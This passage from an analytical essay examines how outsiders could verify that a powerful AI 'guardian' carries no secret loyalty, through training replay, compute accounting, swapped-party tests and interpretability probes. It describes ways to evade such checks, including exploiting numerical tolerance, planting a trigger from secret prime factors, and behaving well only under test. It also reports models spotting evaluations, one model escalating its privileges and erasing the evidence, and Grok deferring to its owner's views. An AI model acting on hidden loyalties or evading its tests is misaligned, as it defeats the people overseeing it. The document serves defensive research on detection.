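The table also assumes that rerunning an altered segment always exposes the alteration. It might not, because even rerunning an unaltered segment usually produces slightly different weights.

The reason is rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different models of chip add them in different orders. Over many steps the small discrepancies accumulate.

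Choi and colleagues deal with this by requiring only that the rerun end close to the reported weights. They divide the distance between the rerun's weights and the reported weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and pass the segment if the ratio is below a threshold. If the weights moved 10 units and the rerun ends 0.1 units from the reported checkpoint, the ratio is 1%. Honest operators would fail if the threshold were too strict, but loosening it leaves room for tampering. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider might deliberately use this room to make imperceptible but harmful changes.

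A check with no tolerance for numerical differences would be better, and engineers have found several ways to achieve this. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer computes at higher precision and stores rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. *Hawkeye* describes how to reproduce the exact matrix arithmetic of NVIDIA's chips on an ordinary processor, provided the verifier knows which chip did the original work. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn rewrote the basic operations of training so that every supported chip adds in the same order and rounds the same way.

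They used this software to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (fragments of text). They then published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone with suitable consumer hardware can replay a step and should get the same result to the last bit. Nobody could replay the whole run on one machine, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each replay some of the steps until they have covered them all. This would suit rival states, because each could rerun the parts it found most suspicious, and a single altered segment would no longer be likely to go undetected. Training with this software takes about five times as long as with standard software.

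*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims for a check that needs less computation. Its software signs a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update. Each record depends on the one before, so nobody can insert or remove one later without breaking the chain. The software also replays a random 1% of the updates. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer, and the method caught added data that the 2023 memorisation test misses. But the attacks in these experiments were spread evenly over the run. If each update has a 1% chance of a replay, operators who tamper with 300 updates have about a 95% chance of being caught, but for 10 updates the chance is only about 10%. The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a deliberately obscure program running on the trainer's own machines. That may be good enough for comparing academic models,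 but an intelligence service would probably find a way round it.

A guardian would be far larger than either of these models, and it would probably acquire its aims in a later phase of training, when developers score the model's actions. Donaghy and colleagues, like Liu and Sharma, tested their methods on the earlier phase, in which a model learns to predict text. In the later phase, the model produces much of its own training material during training, so nobody can hash that material in advance. Choi and colleagues say their defence against invented histories does not apply to this phase. Liu and Sharma's method should in principle work for any self-contained rule for updating the weights, so operators could at least record the material and let the verifier replay the updates.

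The verifier would also have to know where the scores came from. If another AI model judged the guardian's behaviour or wrote some of its training examples, the guardian could pick up any loyalty that model had, even if the training run matched its declaration exactly. The verifier would then have to check how the other model was trained, and perhaps also the models that helped to train it.

### Accounting for the computing

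Reruns can check only the training that operators have declared. To find undeclared training, Shavit suggests that AI chips save a hash of the weights they hold in memory at random moments. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which declared run had produced each set of weights. If the owner has 100,000 chips, he calculates, inspectors would need about 770 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a very large forbidden run (around 10²⁵ operations) within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about thirty times smaller, they would need some 24,000. Shavit's scheme does not cover fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further), which can take even fewer operations.

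*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a wider system. Its verifier has to establish that computing is used as declared and within the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually be sufficient on its own, so that one could make up for a failure in another. Some layers could provide evidence about the goals a model was trained to pursue, while others mainly show how much computing took place.

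| Layer | What the verifier would use | Bearing on a secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data that the chips ran | Direct, because the records could show what went into the weights |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Fairly direct, because the traffic might contradict the declared run |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements, together with reruns on trusted chips | The sensors show only how much computing took place, but the reruns test the declared data and code |
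| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on whether anyone outside the plot knows |
| Interviews | Questioning of staff | Depends on whether those who know can lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Could reveal a plot, but other countries would struggle to check the finding |

Computing is hard to measure from outside because an AI chip may achieve anything from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have organised it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how much time or power the declared work should have taken, then checking whether the actual amount was much higher.

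Even a very good account of the chips' use leaves enough room to train in a hidden loyalty. If inspectors can't explain 1% of what 100,000 chips did in 90 days, the gap is 90,000 chip-days. Donaghy and colleagues trained their whole model with 48 chips in about 28 days, or roughly 1,300 chip-days, so the gap is large enough for more than 60 such runs. Baker and colleagues, who deal with projects that use thousands of chips for months, say that a rule about 90% of a model's training data is within their scope but a rule about all of it may not be, and the remaining 10% could easily be enough to train in a loyalty.

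Outsiders checking a guardian have to establish the history of only one file, which is easier than an arms inspector's task of showing that nobody has trained a banned model anywhere. If the operators secretly fine-tune a copy of the guardian, its weights and hash will differ from the original's, and it can do no harm as the guardian unless they put it into service. Hidden computing still matters, because operators could use it to prepare a false training record or build a substitute. But a small gap in the record of computing use is less serious if every step of the declared training run has been replayed and only the resulting file can run.

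Baker and colleagues think the layers based on chips and attached devices can probably be circumvented until much more research is done, and rivals would also have to trust the verification hardware. The layers based on people could start sooner. A large AI project has hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a secret training run. But only a few people would need to know about a loyalty that takes a few data points to train, and the rest of the staff, like most of Crypto AG's, would have nothing to report.

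### Total research transparency

Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, has a stronger remedy, which the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Anyone could see roughly what a company's own researchers can see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, argued in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that if a company has an army of AIs, people deserve to know exactly which values it is putting into them.

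In the blog post, a researcher at METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, argues that total transparency would make it much harder for a company to insert secret loyalties. An ordinary auditor has to know what to ask. When METR prepared a report on the risks at several AI companies, it had to show in advance why each question mattered, and the answers it received had been checked by lawyers and communications staff. A friend of the researcher compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. Under total transparency, outsiders could look for themselves. Researchers at competing companies would know enough to recognise an unexplained dataset and would have a strong reason to publicise it. Anyone trying to insert a secret loyalty would have to do so in view of these researchers or find a way to hide the work.

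According to the same post, this would essentially strip companies of their intellectual property and the United States of a large part of its lead over China, and the world will probably have to settle for third-party audits. Equipment is a much smaller obstacle. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that their owners could declare, and the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. After that, verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

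Openness may itself be dangerous. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that published research could lead to an algorithm efficient enough to build a superhuman system on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict the spread of such knowledge. Someone replied that restricting what researchers may say would have some benefits, but would probably also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The critic has a point in the case of a guardian, because publishing its training recipe before it is in place would help others build a competitor, and preventing that is part of the guardian's job.

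A compromise would be to open the guardian project fully to every state that signs the mandate, without requiring the same of other AI research. The leading companies would still lose a lot, because a guardian would presumably use their best methods, but the loss would be easier to justify for a single project that would be given exceptional power. To use this access, the signatories would need capable AI reviewers of their own, because a project run largely by AI systems would generate more code and records than people could read.

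### Data that pass inspection

Even if outsiders have replayed every training step and know that the declared data produced the weights, they still have to decide whether the data are harmless. Baker and colleagues list several ways to check, such as comparing the data's statistics with expected values, tracing samples to their original sources, and asking a capable AI model to look for anything malicious. However, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Data that instil a loyalty might pass in the same way.

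Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their audit lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The auditor can be certain which data and code went in, but not what the model learned from them. The audit is still much better than relying on the operators' word, because anyone who wants to plant a loyalty has to use material that rivals can examine and that stays in the record.

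Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such records so they can be analyzed once methods improve, because the prospect of discovery might deter violations. It would deter a company that expects to answer to a regulator in five years, but operators who expect their guardian to be in control by then would have less to fear.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Records can also protect honest developers from suspicion. A set of numbers that helps secure much of the web illustrates this.

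Elliptic-curve cryptography lets two computers communicate securely, or check a digital signature, using a mathematical curve that everyone has agreed on. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published several such curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that part of each curve was derived by putting an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function. This was supposed to make the curves "verifiably" random. Anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that the seed led to the curve, but the seeds came without an explanation. Jerry Solinas of the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly generated them in 1997.

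The hash prevented anyone from choosing a weak curve first and then working backwards to a seed. But the NSA could have tried many seeds. If it knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have found a seed for a weak curve after about a million attempts, and the published calculation would still have checked out. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) examines this kind of sabotage, in which an authority publishes a curve with supporting data that satisfy the public's test. It does not claim that anyone sabotaged the NIST curves, but outsiders could not rule it out.

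The origin of NIST's elliptic curve seeds became harder to trace over time. Steve Weis asked NIST for the source material in a freedom of information request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, and NIST replied in September 2019 that it had no relevant documents. Solinas died in early 2023. In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Schneier reports a rumour that the seeds were hashes of English sentences, and a $12,000 prize for anyone who could recover the sentences.

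*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports that one of the company's internal models traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. If the NSA was honest, it was under suspicion for a quarter of a century because nobody had kept, or at least released, a short note on how the seeds were generated.

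A training run involves many choices of this kind, from the random seed to the threshold at which a filter discards a document. Most will be innocent, but years later an unexplained innocent choice looks much like a suspicious one. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a suitable basic record: signed statements of the versions of the data and code, the settings, the random seeds, the hardware and the times, all tied to the hash of the finished model. For a guardian, the operators should also write down the reason for each unusual choice when they make it, and give the other parties a dated copy. A reason written ten years later would be much weaker evidence, because the operators could fit it to whatever people had come to suspect.

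The parties can choose the random numbers jointly, which is better than keeping a note. Choi and colleagues' formula leaves the developer one free number, the seed, with about 4 billion possible values. This leaves less room for abuse than the curve seeds did, because testing a seed's effect on the finished model would take a whole training run. Even so, the operators don't have to be the ones who choose it. Each signatory could pick a secret number and submit its hash. Once all the hashes were in, the signatories could reveal their numbers and combine them into the seed. Nobody could steer the result as long as at least one signatory had picked at random and kept its number secret until all the hashes were in.

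## Testing whether its decisions change when the parties are exchanged

Outsiders who have checked every step of the training still don't know what the guardian learned from it, so they will also want to see how it decides. Testers can give it invented cases, because a biased guardian might show no bias in real ones until the one decision that mattered. In a paired test, they give the guardian the same case twice and exchange only the identities of the parties. If the guardian would stop country A from seizing an island that belongs to B, it should also stop B from seizing the same island from A.

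Over many such pairs, testers can measure partiality as

Δ = P(intervenes | A is the aggressor) − P(intervenes | B is the aggressor).

An impartial guardian has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means it is stricter with A, and a negative Δ means it is stricter with B.

Take a border incursion. Forty armoured vehicles cross three kilometres into a neighbour's territory at night, and their government calls it a navigation error. The mandate tells the guardian to stop invasions but to leave honest mistakes to the diplomats, so it has to judge which this is. Testers write 1,000 variants with different terrain, radio traffic and numbers of vehicles, and run each one with A and then with B as the intruder. Suppose they get these results:

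| | Intervenes when B intrudes | Holds back when B intrudes |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes when A intrudes | 860 | 60 |
| Holds back when A intrudes | 10 | 70 |

The guardian intervened against A 920 times and against B 870 times, so Δ = 0.92 − 0.87 = 0.05. The evidence of partiality is in the 60 + 10 = 70 pairs where the two decisions differed. Even a fair system would produce some of these pairs, because language models usually choose words partly at random and a small change can tip a close decision, but they would split about evenly. In a fair system, a split as lopsided as 60 to 10 would occur by chance about once in a billion tests.

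Testers should report the number of mismatched pairs as well as Δ, because opposite biases cancel out in Δ. Suppose the guardian was lenient with A in 35 river crossings and with B in 35 mountain passes. Δ would be zero, but a country whose only exposed border is a river would have good reason to object.

### Which differences should count

Real states differ in more than name. If A has nuclear weapons and B has none, stopping A's column could start a far worse war. A guardian that hesitated only before stopping A might be prudent, or it might be letting every nuclear power invade. The mandate has to settle whether nuclear weapons should affect the decision. If they should, testers exchange the weapons along with the names, so that the intruder is the nuclear power in both versions and any remaining difference must have another cause. If they should not, testers leave the weapons with A and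 count unequal decisions as partiality.

A state's record is harder to deal with. Suppose A has invaded two neighbours in the past twenty years and B has invaded nobody. That history is evidence about what A's column is doing, and a good intelligence analyst would use it. But a guardian that used it would always stop A on weaker evidence than it would need to stop B, and A's government would call that partiality.

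Each side of this argument rests on a defensible definition of bias. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) distinguish bias as a departure from equal treatment from bias as a departure from how countries actually behave. They use the second definition for international relations because states do behave differently. That makes sense for a model that forecasts United Nations votes, but it is less obviously right for a guardian that uses force. A possible compromise is to let a state's record affect how closely the guardian watches it, but not how much evidence the guardian needs before it intervenes.

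Exchanging facts also has a practical limit, because the guardian has enough information about the world to detect that some of the resulting cases are fictional, such as one in which Switzerland sends an aircraft carrier. Invented countries avoid this problem, but a dispute between two of them would not reveal loyalty to a real state.

It is hard to hide the parties' identities from an AI. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tried to conceal the countries in a set of legal analyses from the AI models that scored them. When they replaced only the names, one of these models still identified both countries in about 45% of the cases involving active conflicts. After they also removed leaders, capitals, characteristic places and other clues, it identified both in 10% of those cases. Such changes would rarely prevent a guardian with satellites from recognizing the parties.

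### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the guardian treats both versions alike in all of n pairs. If its true rate of discrepancies is r, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that testers can't exclude at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a guardian's decision never changes across 3,000 pairs of cases with the parties exchanged, outsiders can say that the rate of such changes is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million pairs, which may be feasible because many copies of the guardian can be tested at once.

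The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If testers produce 3,000 pairs by changing the details of 60 basic scenarios, they may learn little more than they would from 60 independent pairs, for which the calculation gives 3/60, or 5%. Abboud and colleagues built their pairs from 61 templates, so they calculated their margins of error over templates instead of individual pairs.

A more serious problem is that the 0.1% is an average over the kinds of cases testers thought of. A guardian might be impartial except in wars that threaten its principal's survival. If such wars make up one in 100,000 of the cases testers draw from, this guardian has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 pairs. The claim "below 0.1%" would be true of it, but it would still betray the outsiders in the crisis they cared about most. A pass hardly changes the result of the updating formula here, because such a guardian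 is almost as likely to pass as an impartial one.

Testers can include many more grave crises than actually occur, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, and calculate a separate bound for each type of case. Three thousand clean pairs about threatened capitals would be much better evidence of how the AI would act when a capital is threatened than 3,000 about fishing boats. But a decisive crisis might combine a new weapon, a collapsing government and a disputed order in a way that nobody thought to test, and even a very large sample gives no statistical bound for a type of case it doesn't include.

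### Partiality in present models

Researchers have run paired tests on language models, but mostly on what the models write rather than what they do. *Poli-Bias* used scenarios involving war crimes, aggression and similar violations, and swapped the aggressor and target within 32 pairs of countries. Seven open-weight models classified the act under law, rated its severity or argued for one side. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers in each of 5,600 pairs and scored how unevenly they treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

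All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than invented or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Much of the raw score was noise. On the contested cases, exchanging the countries produced a score of about 3.8, but just rewording a scenario's opening line, with the countries left in place, produced about 2.5. Reporting only the 3.8 would greatly overstate the bias.

When the answers favoured one side, they favoured Ukraine over Russia in 86% of cases and the United States over China in 76%. But the judge may have contributed to these results. In a smaller sample, answers favoured the United States over China 79% of the time when the judge could see the names, and 54% when it couldn't. Abboud and colleagues can't tell whether the judge was prejudiced or whether hiding the names removed information it was right to use.

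Two Chinese models from the Qwen3.5 family had the largest gaps and were especially uneven in cases involving China. One of them disputed the premise for only one of the two countries in 22% of contested pairs. In one example, the larger Qwen model was told that Saudi Arabia had dropped a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building and killed Yemeni civilians, and it analysed the case directly. When Yemen dropped the bomb, the model first objected that Yemen's forces have no such capability. The objection may well be accurate, but the model still treated the two countries differently. Both Qwen models became more even when they were instructed to accept the stated facts, so at least part of their unevenness came from knowledge of the world rather than a preference for one side.

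In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from 2024 to advise governments. They wrote 400 scenarios with exchangeable countries, which gave 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a government declares a border treaty void and considers sending troops into the disputed area. The two roles go to China and Russia, then the reverse, and so on through India and Pakistan, Iran and Iraq, and other pairs. When the only options were force or no force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, Russia or India.

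Those models are long out of date, but the result is still hard to interpret. A model that urges the United States to attack might be biased in favour of American power, or it might predict that the United States would show little restraint. Tests of a guardian should be easier to interpret, because they measure whom it would stop.

Choi, Choi and Jang tested four older models using 722 records of the UN Security Council. In one of their five tests, they took resolutions that had passed, told the models falsely that a permanent member had vetoed each one, and asked which member it was. The models mostly blamed Russia. Across the five tests, the models placed China and Russia further towards opposition, and the United States, Britain and France further towards support, than the reference points justified. Blaming Russia is a sensible guess given its long history of vetoes, but a guardian that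 used the same reasoning to decide who had fired first would be judging the parties by their reputations.

Governments have begun to make such measurements too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the questions came from a set of politically sensitive ones. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports about 26% agreement with the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. Testing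 only in English, as Abboud and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues did, would have missed most of this agreement.

CAISI's scores count the Chinese Communist Party's talking points without a paired test for Washington's, so they can't show whether American models lean toward Washington. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may be sound, but a reader in Beijing would have little reason to take them on trust.

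Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's views is the clearest case of a deployed model deferring to one person. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and it searched X for Musk's posts before replying. xAI explained, in a statement Willison (2025) quoted four days later, that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI changed the instructions Grok receives before each conversation and said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

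Exchanging Israel and Palestine in a test case would at most have shown that Grok leaned towards one of them. Users learned the reason for its leaning because they could see it search for Musk's name. A better test for loyalty to Musk would keep the dispute the same and give the model two sets of search results in which Musk takes opposite sides. Likewise, a guardian's testers should reverse the suspected principal's interests as well as exchange the parties, since the principal may not be a party to the dispute.

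### Knowing whom to suspect

This test requires a suspect, and outsiders can usually name a few, because a secret loyalty serves someone who had a motive and access to the AI's training. Strange aims that an AI developed by accident could be almost anything. Dave Banerjee, who works on protecting AI systems from tampering, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, who are leaders of AI companies and senior officials in the United States, allied governments and adversarial states. Including all the technical insiders with access to training raises his estimate to between 500 and 2,000 people, most of them low priority. At 3,000 pairs per suspect, the test would require 75,000 pairs for the short list and 6 million for the longest.

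His list reflects an American view of who the adversaries are, and officials in Beijing or Brasília would write a different one. The simplest solution is to test every name that any party puts forward, which would include the operators because almost every outsider would name them.

Testers also have to know what each suspect wants. A company's chief executive may care little about who controls a particular valley but a great deal about which countries can build data centres. The real principal may also be missing from the list of suspects, as the American and German intelligence services would have been from most lists of Crypto AG's owners. Even a correct name may not be enough. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits limited to querying a model rarely exposed a planted loyalty, even when the auditor knew whom the model served.

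### Models that recognise a test

A biased guardian could pass every paired test if it could tell tests from real cases. Seeing the same incursion twice with the flags exchanged would be the most obvious giveaway, so testers can give each version to a fresh copy of the guardian with no memory of the other. But a single version may still look artificial.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to think that testers can keep a system from knowing when it is being tested. If they are at least as capable as the system, they will notice any flaw that would reveal the test, and they can either remove it or design the test so that the system can't be sure. If the system is slightly more capable, several fast testers working together might make up the difference. The essay adds that an institution could avoid the problem entirely by never improving its AI.

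The argument is fairly convincing for an institution that tests its own AI workforce. It is much weaker for outsiders testing a guardian, because their systems will be less capable than the guardian, perhaps by a lot. If the guardian keeps improving itself, a test that fooled it in its first year might no longer work in its third.

Current models already recognise many tests. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model often remarked that it was being tested and the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A model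 may also suspect a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of such suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the company's report.

Researchers disagree about how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. In another episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or deleting a model's remarks about being tested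 had at most small effects on its answers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test could behave worse, since nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

The small effects are only mildly reassuring, because most of these models had nothing in particular to hide. A guardian with a planted loyalty would have a reason to behave well in tests, and its makers could train it to do so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment closer to this case, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity while it was answering, it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

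This is a small version of a remedy that *AGI and Lock-in* proposed in 2023, which is to alter the system's belief that it is being tested and see what it does. Anthropic tried something similar before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how its researchers adjusted internal features connected with evaluation, which made the model mention less often that it was being tested. But a model that has stopped mentioning a test may still suspect one. Outsiders could use this remedy only if the operators gave them access to the guardian's internal activity.

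The essay also suggests treating any attempt to work out whether a situation is a test as a "red flag". If ordinary models now raise this question in more than a quarter of transcripts, that rule would flag them too often to be useful, though it looked useful in 2023.

### Crises that testers cannot stage

Even testers who can fool the guardian can't recreate some situations, because they can't produce the necessary input. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a number so large that nobody can find its prime factors in a reasonable time. A principal could create such a number by multiplying two enormous secret primes, then train the guardian to obey whoever supplies those factors. The guardian could check them instantly by multiplying them. Testers who discovered the product would still not know the primes, so they could never trigger the behaviour. The guardian would pass every test until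 the principal included the two primes in an ordinary input, such as a routine weather report.

Even without a planted password, a guardian could hide its bias by behaving impartially until it had more evidence of a real war than anyone could have faked. Testers can forge a satellite image, but they would struggle to forge six months of images that agree with the phone traffic, grain prices and train timetables of two countries. Replaying the records of a past war with the countries exchanged would not help much, because testers would have to alter millions of details consistently and the guardian would probably know how the original war went.

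The essay's first answer is to supervise the system whenever it receives an input that testers could not have generated. For a guardian, this might mean that a second system or a group of people must approve its decisions in any crisis unlike the tested ones. These supervisors would need the power to order an intervention as well as to block one. Supervision would be hardest in these crises, because time would be short and the guardian would understand the situation better than its supervisors. The outsiders would also have to find out whom the supervisors served.

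The essay also proposes searching the system's internal workings for traces of the loyalty, which might appear there long before a crisis reveals the loyalty.

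## Searching the model's internals for a favoured party

To search a guardian's internals for loyalty to a particular party, inspectors would use interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity to find out what it represents and aims at. They need white-box access, which lets them see the model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers, because black-box access only lets them put questions to the model.

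A language model passes each fragment of text through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for that fragment. The activations change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same. Inspectors can therefore record the activations while the guardian considers an incursion by A, then swap the countries and record them again.

### What would count as favouritism

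In their research agenda on secret loyalties, Kwon and colleagues give inspectors a fairly precise target, which is to determine whether the model gives one entity a special status in guiding its actions, compared with matched controls. A matched control is an entity that resembles the suspected one but that nobody had a motive to favour. An assurance based on interpretability would claim that no entity has this special status.

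Lamerton and Roger show why the controls matter, although they looked only at behaviour. They audited a model that was secretly loyal to one politician, using prompts that revealed the politician's name and the circumstances that activated the loyalty. The model behaved loyally in 18% of its answers, compared with 4–8% when they substituted four other politicians. Without this comparison, the 18% could have come from a model that would do the same for any politician.

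The main difficulty in searching a guardian's internals is telling whether it favours a country or just knows a lot about it. Its training data would contain far more about the United States than about Bhutan, so its activations would be richer whenever the United States came up. It would also have to understand what each government wants in order to foresee an invasion. An analyst in Warsaw may understand Moscow's interests better than almost anyone without serving them. A detailed representation of the operators' interests is therefore not evidence of loyalty. To show loyalty, inspectors would need to find that this representation affects the guardian's decisions more than the equivalent one for a control party does, beyond any difference the mandate requires. They usually have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the decision changes.

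Kwon and colleagues warn that a narrow loyalty, which may be little more than an association between a trigger and a response, might leave a fainter trace than a broad one. Their agenda has five lines of work: finding and removing loyalties in finished models, building test models with known loyalties, trying existing defences on those test models, studying which ways of installing a loyalty are practical, and protecting the monitoring systems, which an attacker could also corrupt.

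### The tools

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Inspectors collect activations from examples they have labelled, such as outcomes that benefit A and outcomes that don't. They then fit a list of numbers w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the outcomes that benefit A and close to 0 for the rest. Here h is the list of activations, and w·h means multiplying each activation by the matching number in w and adding up the results. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model. It doesn't show that the model uses it, and inspectors have to know what they are looking for.

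A sparse autoencoder can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. It learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

In a common version, the f's can't be negative, and training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + … + fₙ), which pushes nearly all the f's to zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a pattern is strongest and give it a label, such as "naval blockade". These labels are guesses, so a pattern labelled "alliance commitments" might track commitments to only one ally.

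Steering changes the activity. Researchers average the activations over two contrasting sets of examples and subtract:

v = average(h in honest answers) − average(h in dishonest answers).

They then add a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, and observe how its answers change. This gives causal evidence, which a probe or a dictionary can't provide alone.

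The newest tools put activations into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a model. The first is left unchanged and supplies the activations, the second is trained to describe them in English, and the third is trained to rebuild them from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activations h and the rebuilt ones ĥ, and that ordinary English replaces the dictionary.

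The descriptions have revealed more than unspoken suspicions of being tested. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. If a guardian let an army through and then wrote "the evidence was unclear", an inspector would want to see similar descriptions.

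But the descriptions also contain made-up claims, so Anthropic reads them for recurring themes and uses other methods to try to confirm what they suggest. Another problem is that the describing model starts as a copy of the guardian, so it might share the loyalty that inspectors want it to reveal.

### A probe for the operators' advantage

Suppose the guardian's operators are in country A. Inspectors write several thousand short descriptions of outcomes, about half of which benefit A, and fit a probe to them. The descriptions cover trade, sport and the weather as well as war, so that the probe doesn't merely detect mentions of A's army. The inspectors then fit a second probe in the same way for B, a country of similar size and power.

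The inspectors then run the incursion from the paired tests, first with A's column crossing into B and then with B's crossing into A. The guardian intervenes in 90% of cases either way. For the outcome in which the guardian does not intervene, the A probe averages 0.93 when A is the intruder, and the B probe averages 0.92 when B is. So far the inspectors have learned only that the guardian's internals represent who would gain if it did not intervene.

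Next they exaggerate the gain. When A is the intruder, they add a multiple of the A probe's w to the guardian's activations, which should make the benefit to A look enormous. When B is the intruder, they do the same with the B probe. These are invented results:

| Intruder | Intervenes normally | Intervenes when the intruder's gain looks enormous |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 71% |
| B | 90% | 89% |

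The exaggeration lowered the intervention rate by 19 points for A and by 1 point for B. The 18-point difference suggests that the guardian gives weight to A's advantage once it is large enough. The paired test missed this because none of its cases mattered enough to A.

Strong steering can confuse a model, so inspectors should also add random patterns of the same size and confirm that these don't have the same effect. They should use several control countries, since B might be the unusual one. If they repeat the test for 25 suspected principals and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an impartial guardian has a 72% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁵). To keep the overall rate near 5%, each test must have a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

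A guardian could still have a hidden loyalty even if a probe for A's national advantage finds nothing. The probe may miss the loyalty completely if the real principal is the owner of a company. It may also miss a loyalty that depends on a password, because the guardian's internal activity may look no different until it receives the password.

### Blind auditing games

Inspectors can test their methods on models whose secrets someone else knows. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues had one group train a model with a hidden objective, while four other teams, with different levels of access, tried to discover it. The model had learned to exploit the biases of the AI system that scored its answers during training. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and to succeed a team had to find the objective that explained them all. Three teams did, according to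 *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

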